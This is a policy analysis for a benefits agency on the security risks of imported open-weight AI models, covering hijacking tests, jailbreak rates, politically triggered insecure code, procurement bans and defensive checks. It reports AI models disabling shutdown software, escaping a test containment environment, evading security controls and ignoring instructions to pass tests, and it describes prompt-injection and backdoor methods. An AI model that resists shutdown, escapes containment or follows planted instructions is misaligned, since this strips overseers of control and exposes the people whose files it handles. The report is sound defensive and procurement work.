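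The most important result for the agency concerned hijacking. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account. Someone can hijack it by hiding an instruction in material it reads, such as a line in an applicant's letter telling it to forward the file to an outside address. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

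The agency needs an absolute rate before it can use the ratio. If six of its 60,000 files a year contain a hidden instruction, a model that follows 3% of such instructions would cause about one incident every five or six years, while a model that follows 36% would cause about two a year. The harm also depends on what the model can do. A model that can't send email can spoil only the summary it is writing.

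### The later reports

CAISI's later reports cover different things, so an importer can't easily follow one kind of weakness from model to model.

| Model and date of report | Where the tested copy ran | Hijacking | Harmful requests | Political slant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and others, September 2025 | CAISI's servers | 12 times as likely as US models | Complied with 94% when jailbroken | Four times as many party narratives | GPT-5 mini 35% cheaper |
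| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Not stated in the summary | Not reported | Not reported | Strong in Chinese, weak in English | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Cloud chips run by CAISI | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CAISI's cloud servers | No success with public attacks | Mixed | Not reported | Not reported |
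| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Tested before the planned release of the weights | Not reported | Helped with cyberattacks | Not reported | Not reported |

The December 2025 report gives the clearest measurement of political slant. CAISI questioned Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages, and its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. An agency that works only in English might never notice the slant, but it could appear when an immigration office uses the model on Chinese documents, where it matters most. CAISI asked direct questions, so the office would still have to test whether the slant affects summaries.

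### How far behind is DeepSeek V4 Pro?

In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap appeared to be about two months. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them used tasks that were not public, so developers were less likely to have trained their models on the answers.

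CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini about 43%.

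The nine benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, abstract puzzles and cybersecurity, and none involves summarising case files. An importer that needs a programming assistant should take the gap seriously, but the agency could well find that V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 write equally useful summaries.

On benchmark tasks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that CAISI considered close enough in ability and price to compare. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips but calculated its cost from DeepSeek's prices for the hosted service, so the figures don't show what it costs to run the model oneself. DeepSeek charges $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.75 and $4.50. For the agency, reading a file of 10,000 tokens and writing a summary of 500 would therefore cost 1.9 cents with DeepSeek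 and 1 cent with GPT-5.4 mini. The difference over a year is under $600, so it should hardly affect the agency's choice, but it shows that a model that is cheaper on some benchmark tasks can be more expensive for a particular use.

### Hijacking and refusals in GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful of the later reports to an importer because it tests security in detail. CAISI ran agents in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in invented emails, calendars and documents. For each model and type of attack, it found the most effective of 31 published attacks, then tried that one on new cases. None of these attempts hijacked GLM-5.2.

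CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks designed for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks better than the other open-weight models but less well than the American hosted ones. This second test better shows how a model would fare against a determined attacker, though it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instruction. In the first test, "never hijacked" means only that the published attacks CAISI tried did not succeed.

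GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks. But it never refused to help in ten exercises that involved building a working attack on software. These exercises had no openly malicious purpose, which probably explains much of the difference. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

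CAISI tested the American hosted models with their suppliers' safeguards on, including separate filters that can block dangerous requests. It added no filters to the Chinese models, because an organisation that downloads the weights doesn't get any. This is a fair way to compare what customers receive, but a less fair way to compare how well the developers trained their models. An American open-weight model run without filters would be a better comparison for training, and CAISI included one, gpt-oss, in its 2025 evaluation.

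### British tests and the emphasis on cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested open-weight models mainly for their ability to attack computers. It found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. If the gap is similar for other work, an organisation that found a closed model good enough last winter may now be able to run a comparable open-weight model itself.

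UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On a benchmark of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes switched off the American models' filters for these tests to measure ability.

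They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian research institute, says UK AISI found that a user could get past DeepSeek's refusals on cybersecurity by asking again.

These results matter more to governments than to the agency, because the agency's officials won't ask a model to write malware. They matter more to the agency if it gives an AI agent access to its network, because an outsider who hijacked the agent could do more damage if the model had strong hacking skills.

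Isolation may also be less reliable for such agents. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3, during a test, broke out of an environment UK AISI had built to contain it. They also mention incidents where American models got around security controls and attacked outside websites, so an importer should plan for such behaviour from any capable agent.

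### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

The American security company CrowdStrike looked for a weakness that would affect the importer directly. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it asked DeepSeek R1 to write programs and added details irrelevant to the programming, such as where the customer was based. It ran the downloaded weights so that filters on DeepSeek's service couldn't affect the results.

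R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when prompts contained no politically sensitive words. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt asked for code for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

This resembles a backdoor, since particular words change the model's behaviour harmfully, but CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had planted it. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have given it negative associations with these words, which then affected the code it wrote. If so, the flaw is similar to the natural backdoors described earlier, though outsiders cannot confirm the cause without knowing how DeepSeek trained the model.

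CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits commercially when customers worry about AI-written code. It also tried many phrases, so the strongest effect it found is likely to be partly luck. No well-known independent replication has settled how large the effect is. A tester would need about 400 programs with the sensitive words and 400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, and would usually miss it with only 50 of each.

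Most importers should worry more about the 19% than about the increase. A company that uses R1 to write software needs to check all of the code it produces, and checks good enough to catch the ordinary flaws should also catch most of the additional ones. The agency doesn't need code, but it could add nationalities and religions to the contractors' names in its own test for triggers.

### Weak safeguards and bad intentions

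A model that answers dangerous questions doesn't necessarily contain a backdoor. A backdoor works against the importer, while a weak refusal lets a user get something that the developer should have withheld. The 94% figure for R1-0528 is good evidence of weak refusals. It is almost no evidence about backdoors, since a model could refuse every harmful request and still have one.

Weak refusals and easy hijacking can result from less safety training alone. Developers have to collect examples of attacks, train the model to resist them and check that it still does its normal work, which costs money and delays the release. DeepSeek may have spent less on this than OpenAI. The large differences between Chinese developers also fit this explanation better than a shared plan to weaken importers. GLM-5.2 resisted every published hijacking attack that CAISI tried, and *Chinese open weight AI models*,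 from the security vendor F5 Labs, found that resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks varied substantially among Chinese models.

Political slant is more likely to be deliberate, because Chinese rules require AI services to respect the state's political values. But a developer that trains its model to avoid criticising the Communist Party would not necessarily sabotage a foreign customer's software.

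A developer's intent matters to an importer mainly when the importer is deciding whether to trust the next version. A careless developer may improve once somebody reports a fault, while a malicious one would try to hide the fault better. The importer needs the same protection today in either case, because an email tool that a hijacker could misuse is dangerous whatever the developer intended.

### Does the result apply to the importer's copy?

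A model's hosted service and its downloaded weights can behave differently even under the same name. In the hosted service, the supplier may add filters, give the model hidden instructions or run a compressed version. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services might give different results from CAISI's tests, especially on security.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public service, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When the model was warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The finding is useful to anyone building an agent on the hosted service, since one clear instruction prevented most of the interference. Anyone running the weights locally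 would have to repeat the test, because Fangcun couldn't see what else DeepSeek's service was doing.

Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released the version named in the report on 17 October, so some of the work presumably involved an earlier version. The group noted that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested. If it behaved better as a result, the 39% figure could be too low for ordinary use.

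Small changes in the set-up can affect scores too. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser benchmark in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published six days later. A special prompt from Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. A difference of that size isn't a good reason for an importer to choose one model over another.

Fine-tuning and compression change a model's weights. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to offer that version to its own users, and it reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that compression hadn't reduced performance much. Those scores were for science and mathematics, so they can't show whether compression weakened the model's refusals. If the agency compresses the model further, or fine-tunes it on 2,000 summaries, CAISI's results will help predict how secure the new version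 is, but they won't be a measurement of its security.

New releases make test results obsolete even sooner. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, CAISI (2026) published its assessment on 17 July, and GLM-5.3 came out in August. The assessment still applies to downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, but not necessarily to the new version. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the results for K3 do not apply to its successor.

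### Can a rival's government test fairly?

CAISI may not be neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, presented the 2025 results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He said they showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", a much broader claim than 19 benchmarks can support. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's finding of a growing American lead with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the lead has stayed roughly constant.

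CAISI's reports are less one-sided than Lutnick's statement. They found that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American competitor and that GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than other open-weight models. CAISI has also published faults in American models. It found that GPT-5 had looked up answers online in three attempts at a cybersecurity benchmark and that OpenAI's o3 had done so in one, while it caught none of the DeepSeek models doing this. Political pressure probably influences which models CAISI tests and which results its officials emphasise more than it influences the measurements.

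American models have undergone some similar tests. When CAISI tried to hijack agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newly designed attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. In a later public contest with UK AISI and the company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and CAISI reports that they hijacked every model at least once. Replacing DeepSeek with an American model may reduce the risk of hijacking but won't remove it.

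European models are largely missing from these tests. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 include no European models in their comparisons, so a Swiss agency choosing between Apertus and a Chinese model can't use them to compare the two models' resistance to hijacking. A model's absence from these reports isn't evidence that it is safe.

Outsiders have confirmed some findings better than others. Several groups agree about GLM-5.3, which NIST called the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and placed about four months behind the leading American systems:

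- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and compared it with Claude models that had all their safeguards on.
- The security company Irregular found that it completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.
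- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after being told not to. A test that recorded only correct answers would have counted these as successes. This may be the most relevant finding about GLM-5.3 for an importer, because a model that ignores an instruction in order to get the right answer in a test could also ignore one at work.

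The exact figures on hijacking and political slant are less well confirmed. CAISI's hijacking benchmark is private, which keeps developers from training on it but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Fangcun's work is useful because a Beijing group has no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models. It found clear improvements over earlier DeepSeek versions, but also remaining problems. In *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, its chief executive said that outsiders can examine a model more fully when its weights are open than when they are closed.

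The agency could use published results to narrow its choice to two or three models and then run a small test of its own. It could hide a harmless instruction, such as "end the summary with the word blue", in each of 300 old files and count how often each model follows it. If a model never does, the agency can be about 95% confident that it follows instructions of that kind less than 1% of the time. As with the tests for backdoors, the agency should test the version that its officials will use.

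## Procurement rules and checks: which ones limit which losses

Most of the recent government rules on imported models concern whose models an agency may use. They can keep case files away from a supplier the government distrusts, but they do little to stop malicious files, and nobody has shown that they do much to stop backdoors. An agency can block most malicious code in an afternoon by requiring a safe file format. Its best protection against a backdoor is to restrict what the model can access and have officials check important decisions. The table compares the main measures, with rough costs for the example agency.

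| Measure | Loss it limits | Cost to the agency | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding a supplier | Data exposure, if the supplier would have run the model; perhaps hidden behaviour | Hours if the model isn't in use, weeks or months if it is | Privacy terms and foreign law; no public evidence of a backdoor |
| AI bill of materials | None directly, but it speeds up the response to all four | Two days, then an hour for each change | Expert judgement, and cases where customers didn't know the base model |
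| Safe file format, official source, hash check | Malicious code, tampering | An afternoon | Measurements and experiments |
| Isolated testing | Malicious code, some hidden behaviour | One to two weeks for each version | Experiments, mostly on planted faults |
| Contract terms | Data exposure, loss of access | A few days of a lawyer's time | Expert judgement |
| Least access to data and tools | Data exposure, damage from hidden behaviour | A few days | Hijacking tests |
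| Human approval | Damage from hidden behaviour | 5,000 hours a year | Mixed, since people also miss errors |
| Logging | Length and spread of any failure | A day, then an hour a week | Expert judgement |
| Tested substitute | Loss of access | Two weeks a year | Cases of sudden withdrawal |

### The DeepSeek order

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. The order's legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the Pentagon also used against Anthropic. The Act created a council of officials from the White House budget office, DHS, the Pentagon, the intelligence services and other departments, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The council recommends orders, and the heads of homeland security,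 defence and intelligence each decide whether to issue them for their own part of government. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* says that a supplier has 30 days to answer a recommendation and 60 days to appeal against an order. The government publishes the orders but not the recommendations, so outsiders see only part of the case against a supplier.

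DHS issued the order months before publishing it. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the notice and its appendix at length, gives the original release date as 24 July, and most other reports agree. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June, but the July date is better supported. Agencies had 60 days from issue to request an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order. Agencies presumably received it directly, but a contractor could have delivered a DeepSeek-based tool in August without knowing about the ban.

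An agency that wants an exception must name the product, explain the need for it (for mission-critical work, for example) and describe how the agency will reduce the risk by other means, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides on each request and may help agencies that lack the staff to comply. The order does not cover national security systems, and The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek. Under the order, however, many federal contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into their own and their subcontractors' products and report anything they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance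 And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

DHS's reasons are mostly about data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where intelligence agencies can demand access to them, and officials' prompts could reveal sensitive information about people or programmes. These are good reasons to keep case files off DeepSeek's own service, but they don't apply to an agency that runs the weights on a disconnected server. DHS also argued that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the research it described concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app, and a flaw in the app is not evidence of a flaw in the weights. CAISI's hijacking tests, which used the weights, would have supported the argument better.

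China's foreign ministry objected that the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far. This objection is weak against the ban on the hosted service because of where the data would go, but it is stronger against the removal of copies that agencies run themselves, since DHS has published no evidence of harm from them.

Many earlier bans covered only DeepSeek's online service. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia then banned it on state devices or networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Several South Korean ministries also blocked it on their computers. Blocking a website directly reduces data exposure, and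 a small team can do it in an hour.

Congress later barred DeepSeek from intelligence systems, with exceptions for national security and research (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence have also issued orders under the 2018 Act. The civilian order is broader because it also covers products developed using DeepSeek (Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI*, 2026), which seems odd given that civilian systems are the least sensitive.

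Other Chinese developers face different restrictions. DARS's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a memo from the office that writes the Pentagon's purchasing rules, tells contracting officers to treat Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, as a Chinese military company for every purpose except one that is before a court. A defence contractor that replaced DeepSeek with Qwen might therefore soon have to replace Qwen too.

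### When does an adapted model still count as DeepSeek?

The civilian order covers outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The notice doesn't define the phrase, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Orders DeepSeek Removed From Federal Civilian Systems, Bans New Purchases* (2026). ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* takes it to mean any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models. On that reading, the order could cover products that contain nothing made by DeepSeek.

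| Product | Contains DeepSeek's weights? | Can a buyer confirm the link? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American company's servers | Yes | If the host discloses it; otherwise only by comparing outputs | Almost certainly |
| A renamed, fine-tuned version | Yes, adjusted | Usually, if the buyer has the weights | Very probably |
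| A different base model trained on DeepSeek's answers | No | Rarely | Unclear |
| Ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help | No | Almost never | Only on the broadest reading |

Some products don't fit neatly into any of these rows. DeepSeek has released small models made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. These contain another company's weights but are DeepSeek products, so the order covers them. If DeepSeek's customers had made the same models, it would be less clear whether the order applied. A security check can also break the rule, because DITTO, the file scanner described earlier, uses a DeepSeek model by default. A contractor that scanned a model with it before delivery might have to report the scan.

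A clearer rule would cover every product that contains DeepSeek's weights, even if they have been adjusted, and would require only disclosure for models trained on DeepSeek's answers. Buyers could often enforce it, because researchers can compare weights. It also fits the risk, since a backdoor is much more likely to survive in adjusted weights than to pass through distillation into another model family. South Korea made a similar distinction when it told its contestants to reset the weights and train them from scratch. If DHS is mainly worried about data going to China, however, the rule should depend on who runs the model, and an exception for isolated copies would make sense.

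### The same law and an American supplier

An agency can lose an American model just as abruptly. President Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products but allowed a six-month phase-out, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). The DeepSeek order requires immediate removal unless the agency gets an exception. Six months matches the longest replacement time DoorDash gave for a Chinese model, so it is probably enough for most tools.

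The 2018 Act's contract clauses require contractors to look for excluded products and report any they find within three business days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A defence contractor that uses Claude therefore has much the same work to do as a civilian contractor that uses DeepSeek. An exclusion can also rest on thin evidence. The district court in California called the government's record on Anthropic "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), though the appeals court later upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act. An importer should therefore prepare to replace any supplier, including one that looks politically safe.

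The two House committees that questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere want to go further than a ban on one company. The House Homeland Security Committee groups the recommendations under five aims:

- build an American alternative
- know what is running
- share threat information and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit extraction
- set durable rules and work with allies

The second and third proposals would help any importer, wherever its model was developed. The fourth would mainly protect American developers from distillation and would limit none of the importer's four losses. The committees consulted leading American developers, which would benefit if customers had to give up cheap Chinese models. That is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

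The committees argue for acting early, citing the Huawei equipment that Congress paid to replace years after the first official warning. Early rules do cost less when dependence grows over time. But most of the models at DoorDash were still easy to replace in 2026, so the government has time to write a precise rule.

### Disclosure

An AI bill of materials lists the models, data and software in each product, with their origins. It makes the response to an attack much faster by showing an organisation which products contain the model it needs to remove, though it doesn't prevent the attack. If the agency uses 12 AI tools and needs two working days to trace the models in each, it would take 24 working days to find every copy of a faulty model without a list. A contractor might take just as long to find an excluded model, which it must then report within three days.

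The agency could start with a spreadsheet that records each tool's base model, the exact version and hash, who fine-tuned it, who hosts it and which data it receives. Larger organisations can use SPDX or CycloneDX, standard formats for software lists that now have fields for AI models. Getting true information is harder, as Anysphere's customers found. An entry that reads "base model unknown" is still useful, because the agency can give that tool less access.

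The Trump administration plans to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026. This would help customers of companies like Anysphere, but it would not help an agency find every tool built on Claude or on a faulty version of Llama. Companies that must already trace their models to comply could list them all with little extra work.

Purchasing rules already require some disclosure. The White House budget office's memorandum M-26-04, of December 2025, requires federal agencies to obtain basic documents when they buy a language model, such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy. It exempts open-source models and national security systems. Exempting open-source models is practical because agencies can download them for free without signing a contract. The national security exemption is harder to defend on security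 grounds, since a hidden fault in a military system could do far more damage than one in a civilian office. The military can apply its own stricter rules, but outsiders may not see them.

A newer clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, took effect on 19 October 2026. The first draft, in March, would have banned every AI component that a non-American organisation had made or controlled. GSA dropped the ban in June after criticism from industry, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the final clause requires contractors to use American systems as far as they can, and to disclose whether anyone changed the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its rules.

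That disclosure would warn a buyer about a model trained to follow Chinese political rules. An American model adjusted for European law might need the same disclosure, so the buyer would still have to ask what had changed. The clause also relaxes its rules on origin for "fully open" models. Apertus, whose data and methods are public, would presumably qualify, but a model with only downloadable weights might not.

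The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document its abilities and limits for the companies that build on it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still summarise their training data. An importer that modifies a model can become the legal provider of the modified version. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold for this at a modification that uses one-third of the computing used to train the original.

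In the earlier example, the agency's fine-tuning takes about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used for the original training, which is far below the threshold. Singapore's further training of Qwen took about 0.3% of the original computing power. Anysphere reportedly used more than five times as much computing power as Moonshot did, so it would count as a provider if it sold the model in the EU. The threshold spares most small importers, but it is a poor measure of risk because somebody can plant a backdoor with 250 documents, which take almost no computing power.

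The agency's use of the model could matter much more. The Act classes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits as high-risk. When those rules take effect, an agency that turns a general model into such a system will become its provider, even if it never changes the model's weights. It will need risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and cybersecurity measures. Systems that only prepare material for an assessment are exempt, unless they profile people. A system that produces plain summaries might qualify, but one that adds a fraud score almost certainly wouldn't.

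### Checks before use

The most practical official advice comes from an Australian-led group of cybersecurity agencies. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, recommends trusted sources, safer file formats, signatures, testing in an isolated environment and security terms in contracts. These recommendations are expert advice, and some have stronger evidence behind them than others.

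The evidence is strongest for safe formats, based on the measurements of model hubs described earlier. Hashes and signatures guard against tampering, but not against a backdoor that was in the model before it was hashed or signed. A small team can do both checks in an afternoon. The team should download the model from the maker's own account, save the exact version and refuse any scripts that come with it.

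Next, the agency should load the model on a machine with no internet connection and no real case files. Any malicious code that the file checks missed will then be unable to reach real case files or send data out. The agency can use the same machine for the tests described earlier, with contractors' names and harmless hidden instructions inserted into invented files. It should also change the dates in those files to next year, because one of the *Sleeper Agents* models behaved differently depending on the year. This takes almost no extra work and tests for a trigger that an attacker might well choose.

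These tests work well against malicious code that acts immediately, but they can miss backdoors and code that acts later. A clean result therefore justifies using the model only with restrictions.

### Limits on what the model can do

The agency's model only needs to read one case file at a time and summarise it, so it can work without an email account, a web browser or access to the full database. CAISI's hijacking tests are good evidence for withholding all three. Setting these limits takes a few days. Keeping them is harder, because somebody will later ask for a useful extra, such as automatic letters to applicants, that gives the model a way to send data out.

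Human approval is worthwhile for actions that are hard to reverse, such as refusing a benefit or sending a letter, but people tend to stop checking a system that is usually reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found this among experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't prevent it. A signature under each summary therefore doesn't show that an official has read the file.

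The agency can measure whether its officials are still checking. Each year it could slip 50 altered summaries into the normal work and correct them before anyone acts on them. If officials catch 45, their true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%. If they catch only 20, the agency should stop assuming that its checks have reduced the possible damage to $2 million. The test would take a few days a year, a small addition to the 5,000 hours the checks already need.

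Logs that record which model version handled which file make a failure cheaper to repair. Suppose the agency discovers a backdoor that responds to one contractor's name. With these logs, it might find 300 affected decisions and reopen them at $4,000 each, for $1.2 million. It might otherwise have to reopen all 10,000, for $40 million. The GSA clause requires suppliers to provide a summary of the steps a system records, but not an explanation of the model's reasoning. Logs can expose data if they contain full prompts, so the agency should record file numbers and model versions and leave the case details in its existing database.

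### Contracts and exits

For a hosted model, the contract provides some of the protection that isolation provides for a downloaded one. With limited exceptions, the GSA clause requires the supplier to keep the agency's files in an agreed place, use them only for the contracted service and delete them when the contract ends. The clause also overrides the supplier's standard commercial terms. A contract can't stop a leak, but it gives the supplier a reason to prevent one and the agency a claim if one happens. There is little evidence yet on how well such terms work for AI.

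The clause also sets deadlines, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Contractors must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model and report incidents that affect government data within 72 hours. If a developer is withdrawing a model, the contractor has five business days to tell the agency and must make its best efforts to provide the successor. If the developer gives only two weeks' notice, the agency could therefore get just one week's notice. The agency should also ask for a minimum notice period for withdrawals, ideally at least as long as it needs to test a replacement.

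At the end of a contract, the supplier must delete fine-tuned weights and other custom work along with the government's data, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. Deletion protects the case files, but an agency that hadn't made other arrangements would also lose the fine-tuned model it had paid for. Even with a copy of the fine-tuning adjustments, it might not be able to use them without the supplier's base model. The agency's 2,000 example summaries are easier to reuse with another model, so it should keep its own copy of them.

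The best exit term is one that requires a working replacement model. Fine-tuning a second open-weight model costs $34 in chip time, and testing it for two weeks a year would cost about $9,600 over three years at $40 an hour. With the earlier example's assumed 30% chance of a $200,000 loss of access, the replacement pays for itself if it reduces that loss by $32,000. It should come from a different maker and, if possible, a different country. An agency that used DeepSeek as its main model and kept a fine-tuned DeepSeek model in reserve would have had to remove both in July 2026.

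### Three uses at the same agency

The agency doesn't need every check for every task. It could sort tasks by how much harm a bad or leaked answer would do, and add checks as the harm increases.

| Use | Minimum checks | When not to import |
|---|---|---|
| Public text, such as drafting a web page from published rules | An entry in the list of models; for a download, an official source, exact version and safe format; an official reads the draft | The law bans the model, or it runs only with the uploader's own scripts and the agency can't isolate it |
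| Personal files, with summaries that only help officials find their way around a file | The above, plus the agency's own server or a host under contract; no outside connection; tests for hidden instructions and likely triggers; logs; a tested substitute | The agency can't control where the files go or can't identify the base model |
| Decisions about benefits | The above, plus a full reading of the file before any refusal, monthly samples and planted errors | Nobody has time to read the files, or the model would make the refusal itself |

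Checks on a model that handles public text take about a day. A hosted model from almost any lawful supplier is acceptable, because the text is already public. The main danger is that a draft misstates who qualifies for a benefit, and the official who reads the draft can check it against the published rules.

For personal files, the checks take roughly six weeks in the first year, or about $10,000 of staff time. That fits easily within the $140,000 set aside for checks over three years. The agency needs to know the base model because it may have to act on a warning about it or a ban. If a supplier refuses to name the model, even in confidence, the agency should choose another supplier.

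Decisions about benefits are more difficult because the checks use up some of the time the model saves. Its summaries save 20 minutes on each of 60,000 files a year, which is 20,000 hours, or the work of about 12 officials. The checks take 5,000 hours, or the work of about three. The agency can staff these checks as long as it doesn't count all 12 jobs as savings. If its budget has already removed those jobs, nobody will be left to read the files. Importing the model would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a hidden fault were below the 4% calculated earlier, and no available test can show that it is. In that case, the agency should keep its simple tool for finding names and dates until it can pay for the checks.

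### Objections to checklists, rules and bans

Security specialists often warn that checklists make people feel safer than they are, and the "safe mode" survey by Digregorio and colleagues supports this warning. The danger is greatest when the form asks only whether somebody did a check. A manager who reads "Model scanned: yes" can't tell what the scanner could have missed. "Followed none of 300 hidden instructions", with the version and date, is more useful because it shows what the agency tested and when the result stops applying. Limits on access keep working even when a check has missed something, so a small team should set them first.

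A second complaint is that detailed rules favour large suppliers. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, that is 0.2% of government sales for a company that sells $100 million, but 20% for one that sells $1 million. Small contractors also depend on the model's developer for news of changes and incidents, and they have little power to demand it. GSA accepted part of this argument when it narrowed its clause and let suppliers reuse some of the security reports they already file, though the suppliers that file such reports are often the larger ones. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured whether small companies have left the market. If they do leave, the agency will have fewer suppliers to switch to, so the rule could increase lock-in.

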